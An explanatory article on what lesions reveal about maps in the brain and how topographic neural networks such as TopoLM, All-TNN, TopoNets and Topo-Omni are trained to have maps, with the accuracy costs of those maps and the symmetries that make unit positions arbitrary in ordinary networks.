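The drug spreads, but on an orderly map this should affect a continuous group of fingers, so it cannot easily explain a normal finger in the middle. Schieber and Poliakov concluded that the control of each finger is spread widely through the hand area. *Motor cortex control of a complex peripheral apparatus* gives a possible explanation. Many neurons in the motor cortex drive muscles of several fingers, and some of those muscles pull on more than one finger because their tendons are connected. Moving one finger alone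 therefore requires actively holding the others still, and a lesion can disrupt this for fingers far from the one that the site supposedly controls.

Independent finger movement seems especially vulnerable to damage in the motor cortex or in the fibres that run from it to the spinal cord. According to a more recent review, *Evolution, biomechanics, and neurobiology converge to explain selective finger motor control*, it is the first ability to decline when weakness on one side of the body develops gradually, as it can with a growing tumour. A neurologist can therefore suspect damage to this system when a hand becomes clumsy, but Schieber and Poliakov's results suggest that the pattern of affected fingers would reveal little about exactly where the damage is.

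An early experiment on the sensory side gave a somewhat different result. Hikosaka, Tanaka and colleagues (1985) injected muscimol into the finger region of area 2, at the back of the sensory strip. The monkeys could no longer coordinate their fingers to pick food out of a small hole, though their hands were not weak and they could still reach. The symptoms varied with the injection site, which suggests some division of labour within the region. But single neurons in area 2 can respond to several fingers, so the division need not be one finger per site.

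### Silencing parts of the object-recognition system

Further along the visual pathway, in the inferior temporal cortex, neurons respond more to objects and faces than to positions. Some researchers had suspected that, apart from a few patches specialised for faces, every part of this region contributes equally to recognising all objects. Rajalingham and DiCarlo (2019) tested this in two monkeys in *Reversible Inactivation of Different Millimeter-Scale Regions of Primate IT*. The monkeys saw an image for a tenth of a second, then chose which of two objects, such as a chair or a dog, had appeared in it. The tests included 6 to 10 such pairs. Each muscimol injection silenced a zone about 2.5 mm across, and the experiment covered 25 sites.

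The researchers scored performance as $d'$, which measures how well the monkey tells two objects apart relative to the noise in its choices. Averaged over all pairs, $d'$ fell by 0.2 and accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, but the loss was uneven. To avoid counting chance differences, the researchers used half of the trials to find the most and least affected pair at each site, and the other half to measure the effect. In that second half, $d'$ fell by 0.44 for the most affected pair and by 0.06 for the least affected, which was not statistically significant. A typical site seemed to matter for about a quarter of the pairs.

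The pattern of losses depended on location. For sites less than 1 mm apart, the noise-corrected correlation between the patterns was 0.92, and it declined with distance. Some similarity between nearby sites is unavoidable, because the affected zones were 2.5 mm across and so shared much of their tissue. But if neurons with different preferences were thoroughly mixed, every injection would cause nearly the same losses. The differences between sites are therefore good evidence of a map that matters for behaviour. The map is loose, since distance explained only about 36% of the variation in similarity between pairs of sites.

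At 11 sites, Rajalingham and DiCarlo had also recorded from nearby neurons before silencing them. How well the neurons' activity distinguished two objects predicted which pairs the animal would become worse at telling apart, but the strength of their responses to an object did not. Neither measure predicted the losses when the recordings came from distant sites. A map of strong responses can therefore differ from a map of what the animal needs for the task, even at the same site.

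### Strokes that affect words, objects and faces

Some of the best-known evidence for specialised regions in the human brain comes from single patients. After a stroke, a few people can no longer recognise faces but still read normally, while others can no longer read but still recognise faces. Researchers usually recruit these patients because their deficits are unusual, so the cases show that such deficits can occur but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

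Rice, Kerry and colleagues (2021), in *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule*, instead recruited patients by the site of their brain damage. All 64 had had a stroke in the territory of the posterior cerebral artery, which supplies the back and underside of the brain. The patients and 46 healthy people took closely matched tests with words, objects and faces. For example, they matched an item to one they had just seen, judged whether it was familiar, and named it.

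| Deficits compared with healthy people | Patients |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Words, objects and faces | 22 |
| Two of the three | 15 |
| Words only | 6 |
| Objects only or faces only | 0 |

For a dissociation, Rice and colleagues required a deficit in one category, a normal score in another, and a gap between the two scores that was abnormally large compared with the gaps among healthy people. Without the gap requirement, a patient could qualify by scoring just below one cut-off and just above the other. Five of the six patients with word deficits met this requirement against both objects and faces. *Face and Word Recognition Can Be Selectively Affected by Brain Injury or Developmental Disorders* reports that six patients in an earlier series of 31 had a deficit in a single category, but only one, whose deficit was with houses, passed a strict test of selectivity.

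These numbers do not rule out specialised regions. The average lesion in the series by Rice and colleagues was 37 cubic centimetres, more than 4,000 times the volume that one muscimol injection silences. Many strokes would therefore have damaged several regions at once. Of the 43 patients with any deficit, 34 did disproportionately worse in at least one category than in another. Healthy people's scores varied very little on words and more on faces and objects, which may have made selective word deficits easier to detect.

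Still, several patients with damage on only one side had trouble with all three categories, and selective word deficits followed strokes on the right as well as the left. Rice and colleagues take this as evidence that both hemispheres contribute to recognising these categories. *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex* (Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to expect mixed deficits. In scans from three people, a face-selective region responded far more to nine face-related concepts than to nine objects. But its responses to all 720 concepts in the dataset formed a smooth gradient, with no gap between faces and everything else, and animals and body parts were among the top ten. Damage to such a region would probably affect more than face recognition.

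In a companion analysis, *Systematic evaluation of high-level visual deficits and lesions in posterior cerebral artery stroke*, Robotham, Rice and colleagues (2023) examined where the damage was in the patients who did worst. Total lesion volume was the strongest predictor in every category, but location also mattered. For words, poor performance was associated with damage on the left; for objects, with damage on both sides; and for faces, with damage mainly in the white matter (nerve fibres) on the right. How far to trust such clusters depends on the method that produces them.

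### How voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping works

The standard way to combine many patients into one map is voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping. It tests each voxel separately.

1. Researchers scan each patient, outline the lesion and warp the brain to a common template, so that a given voxel refers to the same place in everyone.
2. They test each patient for the deficit of interest.
3. At one voxel, they divide the patients into those with damage there and those without, and test whether the deficit is more common or more severe in the first group.
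4. They repeat this at every voxel that enough patients have damaged, with a stricter threshold to allow for the many thousands of tests.
5. They report the cluster of voxels that passes, often by its centre or by the region that contains most of it.

The procedure assumes that damage to each voxel is unrelated to damage anywhere else. Strokes violate this assumption because a blocked artery cuts off blood to all the tissue it supplies. This can badly distort the results.

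Suppose a function depends on area A, and damage to either half of A disrupts that function. Area B has nothing to do with the function but shares an artery with A. Of 110 patients, 20 have damage to the front half of A and to B, 20 to the back half of A and to B, 10 to B alone, and 60 elsewhere. The 40 patients with damage to A have the deficit.

| Location of the voxel | Deficit among patients with damage there | Deficit among the others |
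|---|---|---|
| Front half of A | 20 of 20 | 20 of 90 |
| Back half of A | 20 of 20 | 20 of 90 |
| B | 40 of 50 | 0 of 60 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of an association at least this strong arising by chance. That probability is about $3 \times 10^{-11}$ for each half of A and $6 \times 10^{-21}$ for B, so the strongest association is in the wrong place. The association is weaker for each half of A because patients with damage to the other half have the deficit too. Adding more patients with the same kinds of stroke would make the wrong answer look more certain.

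### Errors that follow the arteries

Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured the size of this problem using real lesions and made-up deficits. The deficits were made up because nobody knows the true location of a real function well enough to check the method against it. They took scans of 581 stroke patients and mirrored the lesions onto one hemisphere. For each of the 90,469 voxels that at least four lesions included, they supposed that an imaginary function depended on that voxel alone and assigned the deficit to every patient whose lesion included it. They then ran the standard analysis and measured the distance from the voxel to the centre of the resulting cluster.

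The average error was 15.7 mm. The representations of the thumb and little finger in area 3b are about 17 mm apart, so a typical error would cross nearly the whole map of the fingers. The errors consistently followed the branching of the arteries, and tended to move functions from the cortex into the deep white matter or towards the path of the middle cerebral artery.

With a single critical voxel, the cluster always includes the right answer, so the error could come from reporting the cluster's centre. Mah and colleagues therefore tried a more realistic version in which whole Brodmann areas, numbered regions from a classic anatomical map of the cortex, were critical. They gave a patient the deficit with 90% probability if the lesion covered at least a fifth of the area. The average error was 15.9 mm measured from the centre of the cluster and 15.2 mm measured from its strongest voxel.

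The most striking failure came when Mah and colleagues simulated a deficit caused by damage to either area 39, in the parietal lobe, or area 44, in the frontal lobe. Both are candidate sites for spatial neglect, a condition in which patients ignore one side of space. The analysis put most of the critical region outside both areas and centred it in a different lobe, in the superior temporal gyrus. An earlier lesion study of real patients had placed neglect in that gyrus. The simulation shows that damage to two other areas could have produced that result, though it does not prove the study wrong.

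Replying to critics in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, Nachev (2014) argued that these errors could explain why so many lesion studies locate functions in white matter. The white-matter cluster for faces in the posterior stroke series could therefore be either fibres that carry information about faces or a cortical site that the analysis has shifted into white matter. Nachev also rejected a common correction, adjusting for the total size of each lesion. Lesions that reach the cortex tend to be larger, so the adjustment counts against cortical sites and can add to the error.

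### Fitting all the voxels together

Mah and colleagues proposed using one model to analyse the whole pattern of damage. They used a linear support vector machine, which works like a linear probe but takes voxels marked as damaged or intact as inputs instead of activations. Training adjusts the weights to separate patients with the deficit from those without it, and large weights then indicate the critical tissue.

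In the example with areas A and B, a model that gives weight to both halves of A and none to B classifies all 110 patients correctly. A model that relies on B wrongly predicts a deficit in the 10 patients with damage to B alone, so those patients show that the deficit depends on A. Without them, damage to B would always coincide with damage to A, and no analysis of these data could separate their effects.

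In the simulated neglect test, the classifier was trained on 556 patients at a time and tested on the other 25. It detected 80% of the deficits and correctly identified 97% of the patients without one. Its largest weights fell in areas 39 and 44, and the false site in the temporal lobe disappeared. For a second pair of areas, chosen because of their possible role in naming pictures, the method reduced the displacement but did not eliminate it. Mah and colleagues warned that the approach needs hundreds or thousands of patients and might not work with more than two critical areas.

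Later tests have supported the arterial explanation more than the proposed remedy. In *Evaluating the granularity and statistical structure of lesions and behaviour in post-stroke aphasia*, Zhao, Halai and Lambon Ralph (2020) analysed the lesions of 70 people with language problems after a stroke. They found 17 interpretable groups of voxels that tended to be damaged together, and these largely matched the territories of arterial branches. When they repeated the simulations with these territories as the critical regions, the errors were smaller than with single voxels or Brodmann areas. This supports the arterial explanation, but it also suggests that stroke data locate a function best when it fills the territory of an artery, which limits their resolution.

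Christoph Sperber and colleagues (2019) tested the remedy more directly in *An empirical evaluation of multivariate lesion behaviour mapping using support vector regression*. In their simulations, a closely related method shifted the estimated locations of functions along the arteries about as much as the voxel-by-voxel analysis did. The success with two pairs of areas therefore does not show that fitting all voxels together solves the problem in general. This approach can use informative patients when they exist, but there may be too few of them among stroke patients.

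### When a lesion can locate a function

A lesion's position is informative only if nearby tissue does related work. This holds well in V1, loosely in inferior temporal cortex, and barely for single fingers in the motor hand area.

Damage at one location must also be independent of damage at others. Xu, Jha and Nachev (2018), in *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping*, imagine a disease that destroys single voxels at random. With enough patients, even the voxel-by-voxel method would then find the right places, including for functions that depend on several areas. With real strokes, the method can pick the wrong place even for a function that depends on one voxel, however many patients are studied. An experimenter who silences units in an artificial network can avoid this bias by choosing each lesion freely.

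Redundancy makes lesion results hard to interpret even when lesions are random. If either of two areas can do a job alone, a patient shows a deficit only after losing both. Suppose each area is damaged in 10% of patients, independently of the other. Only 1% would have damage to both, or about 6 people in a sample of 581, and most patients with damage to either area would show no deficit. Similar redundancy may protect object recognition. Rajalingham and DiCarlo cite experiments in which removing much of the inferior temporal cortex from both hemispheres lowered monkeys' scores by only 10 to 15 percentage points, when a complete loss would have lowered them by 40. A mild effect can therefore mean that a region does little, or that other regions can do its job.

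Areas can also interfere with one another. Xu and colleagues cite cases where neglect caused by damage on one side of the brain disappeared after further damage to the frontal lobe on the other side. A lesion can also disable tissue it didn't touch. *Reversible deactivation of motor cortex* (Bresee, 2024) reports an experiment on macaques that evoked movements from the posterior parietal cortex, which lies behind the sensory strip, and then silenced parts of the motor cortex. The movements weakened at 28% of the parietal sites and vanished at the other 72%. Someone who saw only the lost movements could easily have attributed the loss to the parietal cortex.

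Finally, researchers have to test what the patient can still do. Someone who fails a face test after a stroke may have lost the ability to recognise faces in particular, the ability to recognise all complex objects, or part of the visual field. In the series by Rice and colleagues, 60 of the 64 patients had some loss of visual field. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities only by testing the other functions with equally difficult tests.

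## How a network is trained to have a map

To give a network a map, designers assign each unit a place on a sheet and then make training depend on those places. Most of them add a penalty for dissimilar neighbours, called a topographic loss. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the total

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{topo}}$$

The first term measures errors on the task, the second measures disorder on the sheet, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the second term affects training. If $\alpha$ is too small, no map forms, and if it is too large, the network loses accuracy. The second term can penalise differences between neighbouring units' activations or between their weights. Other methods restrict the connections or change the rule that updates the weights, instead of adding a penalty.

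### Correlated activations

One widely used loss comes from a family of vision models called TDANN (topographic deep artificial neural network). Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) applied the loss to a language model in *TopoLM*. The calculation has four steps.

1. Run a batch of inputs through the network and record every unit's activations.
2. For each pair of units $i$ and $j$, compute $r_{ij}$, the correlation between their activations across the batch.
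3. For the same pair, compute a proximity $d_{ij}$ that shrinks as the units get further apart on the sheet.
4. Correlate the list of $r$ values with the list of $d$ values, and convert the result into a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{topo}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \operatorname{corr}(r, d)\big)$$

The loss is 0 when the two lists match perfectly, 0.5 when they are unrelated and 1 when they run in opposite directions. Topo-Omni, the multimodal model by AlKhamissi and colleagues, uses $d = 1/(1 + \text{distance})$. The distance is the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps, so diagonal neighbours are one step apart.

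Suppose three units, A, B and C, sit in a row. The activations of one pair correlate at 0.9, and those of the other two pairs correlate at 0.1.

| Pair | Proximity | Correlation if the similar pair is adjacent | Correlation if the similar pair is at the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B and C | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A and C | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **corr(r, d)** | | **0.5** | **−1** |
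| **Loss** | | **0.25** | **1.0** |

The first arrangement is much better but not perfect, because B and C are adjacent but hardly correlate. A loss of 0 would require A–B and B–C to correlate equally, and more strongly than A–C (for example, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2). In a real network, the units' positions stay fixed during training, and their weights change until adjacent units correlate more strongly than distant ones.

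The loss depends on the pattern of the correlations, not their size. Values of 0.06, 0.06 and 0.02 also give a loss of 0, although these neighbours are almost uncorrelated. A low loss therefore shows that similarity declines with distance, but not that neighbours are strongly alike.

TopoLM is a transformer, the standard design for language models. Each of its 12 blocks has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. Each part has its own sheet of 28 by 28 units, making 24 sheets. One sheet contains about 307,000 pairs of units, so for every batch Rathi and colleagues computed the loss on five random neighbourhoods per sheet, each reaching five units in every direction from its centre.

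A transformer block adds its output to a running total that it passes on to the next block, so a pattern formed early can travel through the whole network. When Rathi and colleagues gave every sheet the same layout, the model lowered the loss by copying one spatial pattern from layer to layer. To prevent this, they shuffled the units' positions separately for each sheet. As a result, TopoLM has 24 unconnected maps rather than one that spans the whole model.

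### Clustering that the loss builds in

This loss depends on distant pairs as well as near ones. In the first arrangement above, suppose the two neighbouring pairs keep their correlations of 0.9 and 0.1, while the correlation between A and C falls from 0.1 to −0.3. The loss drops from 0.25 to 0.12. Training can therefore lower the loss by making units at opposite ends respond less alike, without making any neighbours more alike.

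Truong and Hasson (2025) argue in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs Through Weight Similarity* that compact clusters are a poor discovery when the loss makes nearby units similar and distant ones different, because clustering is then "mandated by successful training itself". In *Beyond topography*, the later version of the study, they add that such losses discourage several separate clusters of similar units, since two matching clusters on opposite sides of the sheet would raise the penalty.

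That second point applies fully only when the loss covers every pair of units. TopoLM and Topo-Omni compare units only within a sampled neighbourhood, so their losses don't penalise two matching clusters that never fall into the same neighbourhood. The objection still holds within each neighbourhood.

The spatial loss also limits what one can conclude from a patch of face units. AlKhamissi and colleagues stress that they gave Topo-Omni no brain data or category labels, and that its clusters come only from the task and the spatial loss. But units that respond to faces tend to be active on the same videos, so their activations correlate, and the loss is lower when correlated units are neighbours. If the network has such units, a successful run should gather many of them together, so the patch is mainly evidence that the training worked. The loss doesn't determine how many patches form or whether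 the network needs them to recognise faces, so those questions need experiments.

### Similar weights

A second group of methods compares the units' incoming weights instead of their activations. In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025) argue that requiring similar weights is stricter than requiring correlated activity. Two units can be active together because they detect different things that often appear together, such as keyboards and monitors. Units with similar weights on the same inputs detect similar things, so their activity is correlated too.

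A standard convolutional image classifier applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image, so a vertical-edge detector works everywhere. In the all-topographic neural network (All-TNN), each position learns its own weights instead. The units form a sheet that keeps the layout of the image, and each position has a small square of units that all receive input from the same patch. The sheet is therefore a map of the visual field before training starts. Training adds an arrangement of the features that the units detect.

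For one layer, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{topo}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{D(w_{i,j},\,w_{i+1,j}) + D(w_{i,j},\,w_{i,j+1})}{2}$$

where $w_{i,j}$ is the list of weights into the unit at row $i$ and column $j$, $N$ is the number of units, and $D$ is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists point in the same direction. Each unit is compared only with the neighbour below it and the neighbour to its right, since the other two comparisons would repeat the same pairs. Opposite edges of the sheet count as neighbours, so no unit sits at a border.

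This formula leaves out distant pairs, so it is minimised when every unit on the sheet has the same weights up to scale. Only the task prevents this, because identical units could not tell objects apart. Such a sheet would not minimise the correlation loss, because if all pairs were equally similar, similarity could not vary with distance.

Truong and Hasson tested local losses of both kinds in small image classifiers. They arranged the 121 units of the second-to-last layer in an 11-by-11 grid and compared each unit with its immediate neighbours (at most eight). One loss averaged the straight-line distance between neighbours' weights. The other averaged $1 - r$, where $r$ is the correlation between neighbours' activations. The weight loss produced smooth maps, but the activation loss produced many pairs of almost perfectly correlated units scattered among units with weak correlations, apparently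 because such pairs are an easy way to lower the average. So a loss that rewards similarity between neighbours does not always produce an orderly map. This makes the smooth maps from the weight loss a more informative result than clusters under the correlation loss, though not a very surprising one, since units with nearly the same weights on the same inputs will respond alike.

The choice of distance measure also matters. Straight-line distance shrinks when all the weights shrink, so a network could halve every weight and constant in the layer, double the weights in the next layer, and get the same outputs with half the penalty without improving the map. Cosine distance prevents this because it ignores the overall size of the weights.

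### Comparing the weights with a blurred copy

Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, also constrain weights, but they do it for a whole sheet at once. Take a layer in which every unit receives the same inputs. For any one input, the weights from it to all the units form a picture on the sheet, with one pixel per unit. If neighbouring units have similar weights, the picture is smooth and blurring barely changes it. Their penalty, called TopoLoss, is

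$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{topo}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{C_i\cdot C'_i}{\lVert C_i\rVert\,\lVert C'_i\rVert}$$

where $C_i$ is one of the $N$ maps that make up the sheet and $C'_i$ is its blurred copy. The fraction is the cosine similarity between the two. To blur a map, the program shrinks it by a factor of three in each direction and stretches it back to full size.

For example, suppose a row has six weights and the blur replaces each block of three with their average. The row 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 stays the same, so its loss is −1, the lowest possible. The row 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 contains the same weights in a different order. Its blurred copy is ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, −⅓, −⅓, −⅓, so its loss is higher, at −⅓.

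Deb and colleagues took the idea for TopoLoss from synaptic pruning, the removal of surplus connections as a brain develops, although TopoLoss removes no weights. It needs no activations or list of pairs, and in preliminary tests it added only 1–2% to the computation. It also works on many designs, including the convolutional networks, vision transformer and two small language models that the researchers trained with it. In the convolutional networks, each position on the sheet belongs to a filter rather than a single unit. Each filter is applied across the whole image, so the sheet can group kinds of features but cannot map the visual field.

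### Local connections in place of a penalty

The Topoformer, by Binhuraib and colleagues, gets its map from changes to the attention mechanism rather than from a topographic loss. In ordinary attention, the network computes three lists of numbers for each word: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one word's query by another's key, position by position, and adds up the products. The higher the total, the more the second word's value contributes to the output for the first.

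The Topoformer arranges the positions in these lists on a grid. It multiplies each number in the key by the sum of the query numbers within a circle around that position, instead of by a single query number. The score $QK^{\mathsf T}$ becomes $QMK^{\mathsf T}$, where an entry of $M$ is 1 if the query position lies inside the key position's circle and 0 otherwise. Adjacent circles overlap heavily, so neighbouring key positions are multiplied by nearly the same sum.

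This organises the queries and keys but not the values. To organise the values, Binhuraib and colleagues changed the next layer, which normally connects every position to every other one. In the Topoformer, it connects each position only to those within a set radius. In preliminary experiments, a clear map formed only when these connections started out large and positive.

Vision models can also use local connections. According to Truong and Hasson, LLCNN, a model by Xinyu Qian and colleagues, averages each filter's output with those of its neighbours on the sheet. Its loss has no term for similarity, but the averaging itself makes neighbours more alike whatever the filters detect, so even random filters would look somewhat smooth. Training can still determine which features end up next to each other.

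### Self-organising maps

The self-organising map, which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in 1982, is older than all of these models. For each input, the algorithm picks a winning unit, usually the one that responds most strongly. It then changes the other units according to how close they are to the winner. In the version that Dehghani, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Credit-Based Self Organizing Maps*, built into a deep network, the update is

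$$w_{ij} \leftarrow w_{ij} + \eta\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert p_c - p_{ij}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)(w_c - w_{ij})$$

where $w_c$ and $p_c$ are the winner's weights and position, $w_{ij}$ and $p_{ij}$ are those of another unit, $\eta$ sets the step size and $\sigma$ the width of the affected area. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, a unit next to the winner moves about 6% of the way towards the winner's weights. A unit three steps away moves about 0.1% of the way. Both $\eta$ and $\sigma$ shrink during training, so the algorithm first sets the broad layout and then refines it.

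Researchers can fit such a map after training, using the network's features. This leaves the network unchanged, so it does not reduce its accuracy. TDANN is a hybrid that uses activations from a pretrained network to choose the units' positions, then keeps those positions fixed while training with the correlation loss.

Applying the map's updates during training is harder because they compete with the updates that improve the task. Dehghani and colleagues found that the classic rule slowed learning and pulled the weights in a direction that made recognition worse. They blamed the rule's choice of winner, which is the filter with the strongest response. That filter tends to match whatever is common in the images, which is not always useful for telling objects apart. Under this rule, most first-layer filters came to detect coloured blobs. The researchers then chose as winner the filter whose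 weights had the largest gradient, meaning that small changes to those weights would affect the task error most. With this change, most first-layer filters detected edges at various angles, as they do in ordinary image classifiers, and accuracy fell much less.

Training a network with a map seems to change what it represents. Deb and colleagues measured effective dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary. Smoother sheets had lower dimensionality, with correlations of −0.85 across their vision models and −0.96 across their language models. Accuracy was a weaker predictor of dimensionality, and its effect was not statistically significant. Some reduction is expected, because units with activations similar to their neighbours' add few new directions.

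### How Topo-Omni is built

Topo-Omni, which AlKhamissi and colleagues released in June 2026, adds a map to an existing model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. This open model from Alibaba has about three billion weights and accepts text, images, sound and video. It has a vision encoder and an audio encoder, each with 32 layers, and a 36-layer language module that combines their outputs and writes the answer.

The researchers inserted a linear projection after every layer, a square matrix $W$ that turns the layer's activations into an equal number of values on a sheet. A second matrix, the pseudo-inverse of $W$, converts the sheet values back before the next layer receives them. Each $W$ began as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, plus tiny random numbers, so the model worked almost exactly as before when training started. All activations pass through the sheet, so silencing part of it affects everything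 downstream.

In each of the three components, the sheets of successive layers are placed next to one another to form one long sheet. The vision and audio sheets are side by side, with the language sheet on top. At every training step the program samples 100 neighbourhoods from this combined sheet, averages each unit's activations over two-second stretches of video and computes the correlation loss. Some neighbourhoods cross a border between components, so the loss can bring together, for example, a vision unit that responds to the sight of a barking dog and an audio unit that responds to the sound.

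Topo-Omni was trained on a small set of 4,364 videos. Its task was to reproduce descriptions of them written by the unmodified Qwen model. This kept its behaviour close to Qwen's while the spatial loss, with a weight of 20, reorganised the sheet. That weight is hard to compare with TopoLM's 2.5 because TopoLM adds up the losses of 24 sheets, while Topo-Omni averages over its neighbourhoods.

The projections make it possible to create a map without changing what the model computes. For example, if a layer has two activations, 3 and 1, a projection could replace them with their sum and difference, 4 and 2. The inverse turns these back into 3 and 1, so the next layer receives the same numbers as before. The same is true of any invertible projection, however much it rearranges the sheet. But silencing a position on the sheet does change what the next layer receives. If the sum were set to 0,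 the inverse would return 1 and −1, so both of the original activations would change.

Training also changed the original network, so the map could come from the projections, from changes inside the network or from both. Training only the projections, with the rest of the network frozen, would help to separate these possibilities. If the frozen network gave an equally good map, the map would be more like one fitted after training than like the maps in TopoLM or the All-TNN.

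### What a map costs in task performance

The table compares topographic models with their non-topographic controls, giving each score as a percentage of the maximum. Scores are comparable across a row but not down a column, because the tests and training differ between rows.

| Model | Test | With the map | Without the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topo-Omni | OmniBench (questions about images, sound and text) | 43.78 | 43.70 |
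| TopoLM | BLiMP (choosing the grammatical sentence of two) | 71 | 76 |
| TopoLM | GLUE (a set of language tasks) | 68 | 65 |
| Topoformer | GLUE | 75.3 | 76.9 |
| All-TNN, $\alpha = 10$ | ecoset (photographs in 565 categories) | 36.0 | 36.9 |

The difference for Topo-Omni is far too small to count as an improvement, and the original Qwen model scored 43.35. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the map did not measurably reduce performance. That is plausible, but the design made this result likely. Training began with a finished model, used that model's own answers as targets, and could build much of the map in projections that don't change the computation. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a map would affect the performance of a large model trained with one from the start.

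TopoLM was trained from scratch, and it did worse than the control on BLiMP, scoring 71% against 76%. Guessing scores 50%, so this gap is about a fifth of the control's advantage over chance. TopoLM was also worse at predicting the next word, with a loss of 3.075 against 2.966, which means it was about as uncertain as someone choosing evenly among 21.7 options instead of 19.4. It did better on GLUE, and Rathi and colleagues suggest this may be because the spatial loss reduced overfitting when they trained the model further on each task.

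Some designs lose accuracy before any map is added. The Topoformer uses a single attention head, meaning one set of queries, keys and values per layer, because several heads would break up the map. An ordinary model with several heads scored 78.1 on GLUE. Using one head lowered the score by 1.2 points, and adding the map lowered it by another 1.6. Both of the Topoformer's changes reduced accuracy in a one-layer version that judged whether film reviews were positive, from 83% without a map to 81% with local pools of queries and 75% with local output connections as well. The All-TNN loses more accuracy before its map is added. A convolutional network of matching size scored 43.2% on ecoset. Using separate weights at each position lowered this by 6.3 points, and the smoothness penalty lowered it by a further 0.9 to 2.4, depending on its strength.

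Estimates of how much accuracy TDANN loses differ widely, mostly because they rely on different controls. Deb and colleagues report that its map lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, by 5% or 6% (the paper gives both figures). They compared TDANN, which learned its features without category labels, with a network trained in the same way. Dehghani and colleagues report a 26% drop, but they compared TDANN with the same architecture trained on labels. Most of the 26% therefore seems to come from learning without labels rather than from having a map.

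Dehghani and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 27% with the classic self-organising map and by 11% with their own version, compared with the network trained on labels. At moderate strength, TopoLoss lowered accuracy less, by 3% with maps in the same eight places as TDANN and by 7% with maps in all 19 convolutional layers. At the highest strength that Deb and colleagues tried, the drop reached 25%, still less than the 41% they report for LLCNN. In Truong and Hasson's small classifiers, moderate penalties lowered accuracy by up to 3%, and the weakest weight penalty slightly raised it on handwritten digits.

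A smooth sheet can partly offset its drawbacks by making a network easier to compress. If neighbouring units have similar weights, a coarser sheet can replace the full one. Deb and colleagues shrank the sheets of a small language model by 80%, which cut the whole model from 125.6 million weights to 102.3 million. Performance held up best in the versions with the strongest maps. Truong and Hasson's weight penalty also made classifiers more tolerant of damage. When they added random noise to the weights between the sheet and the output, accuracy on handwritten digits fell by 5–10% with the weight penalty, compared with 10–20% with the activation penalty. The control also did worse than the weight-penalty models. This tolerance is useful in a working system, but, like redundancy in the brain, it could make a function harder to remove.

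## What position means when units have no physical layout

The sheet in a topographic network exists only in its training code. The designers choose a grid and assign units to it, and they could have assigned them differently. If a unit's position is just a label, a map might show only how the designers arranged the labels. This is true of ordinary networks, as a line of algebra can prove, but for topographic networks it depends on the type of layer and on what the training changed.

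### Reordering the units

Take a network with one hidden layer, $y = Vf(Ux)$. The matrix $U$ turns the input $x$ into one number per hidden unit, $f$ acts on each number separately (for example, by replacing negatives with zero), and $V$ combines the results. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders a list without changing its values. Reordering the rows of $U$ and the columns of $V$ to match gives

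$$VP^{\mathsf T}f(PUx) = VP^{\mathsf T}P\,f(Ux) = Vf(Ux)$$

The first step works because $f$ acts on every unit in the same way, so reordering the units before or after applying $f$ gives the same result. The second works because $P^{\mathsf T}$ undoes $P$. Both networks give the same output for every input, so the order of the units carries no information about what the network does.

According to *Model Merging* (2026), a network whose hidden layers have $d_1, \dots, d_L$ units has $d_1! \times \dots \times d_L!$ equivalent orderings. The single layer of 121 units that Truong and Hasson arranged in a grid has about $8 \times 10^{200}$.

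Measurements from Ranka and colleagues agree with the algebra. They placed the units of their non-topographic control on a 16-by-24 grid and picked the 16 units most active for each class of image. These units were 10.60 grid steps apart on average, compared with 10.62 expected for units picked at random.

### Layers that can also be rotated

Some layers can be rotated as well as reordered. Without $f$, the network is $y = VUx$, and the next layer can undo any rotation $R$ of the hidden activations, because $VR^{-1}RUx = VUx$. Each new unit is a blend of the old ones, so a single unit in such a layer has no special meaning, wherever it sits.

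Applying $f$ to each unit removes this freedom. Suppose two units have totals of 3 and −3, which $f$ turns into 3 and 0. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives 4.24 and 0, which $f$ leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives 3 and −3 instead of 3 and 0, so the network now computes something different. Researchers say that a layer has a privileged basis when the axes for its individual units are special in some way. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that functions like $f$ create such a basis, which makes single units more likely to be meaningful.

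Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether a network could adapt to different axes. They took an image classifier with 92% accuracy, randomly rotated the totals in its first layer, froze that layer and retrained the rest. They then did the same to each later layer in turn. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained.

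In a transformer's feed-forward layers, a function like $f$ acts on each unit, but no such function acts on the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. Blocks read from the stream and write to it through full matrices, so one can rotate the stream and adjust the matrices to compensate. *ARO* (2026) shows that this works exactly with RMSNorm, which rescales the activations by their overall size, because rotation does not change that size. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out that other common components, such as bias terms and the older LayerNorm, restrict this rotational symmetry or make it only approximate.

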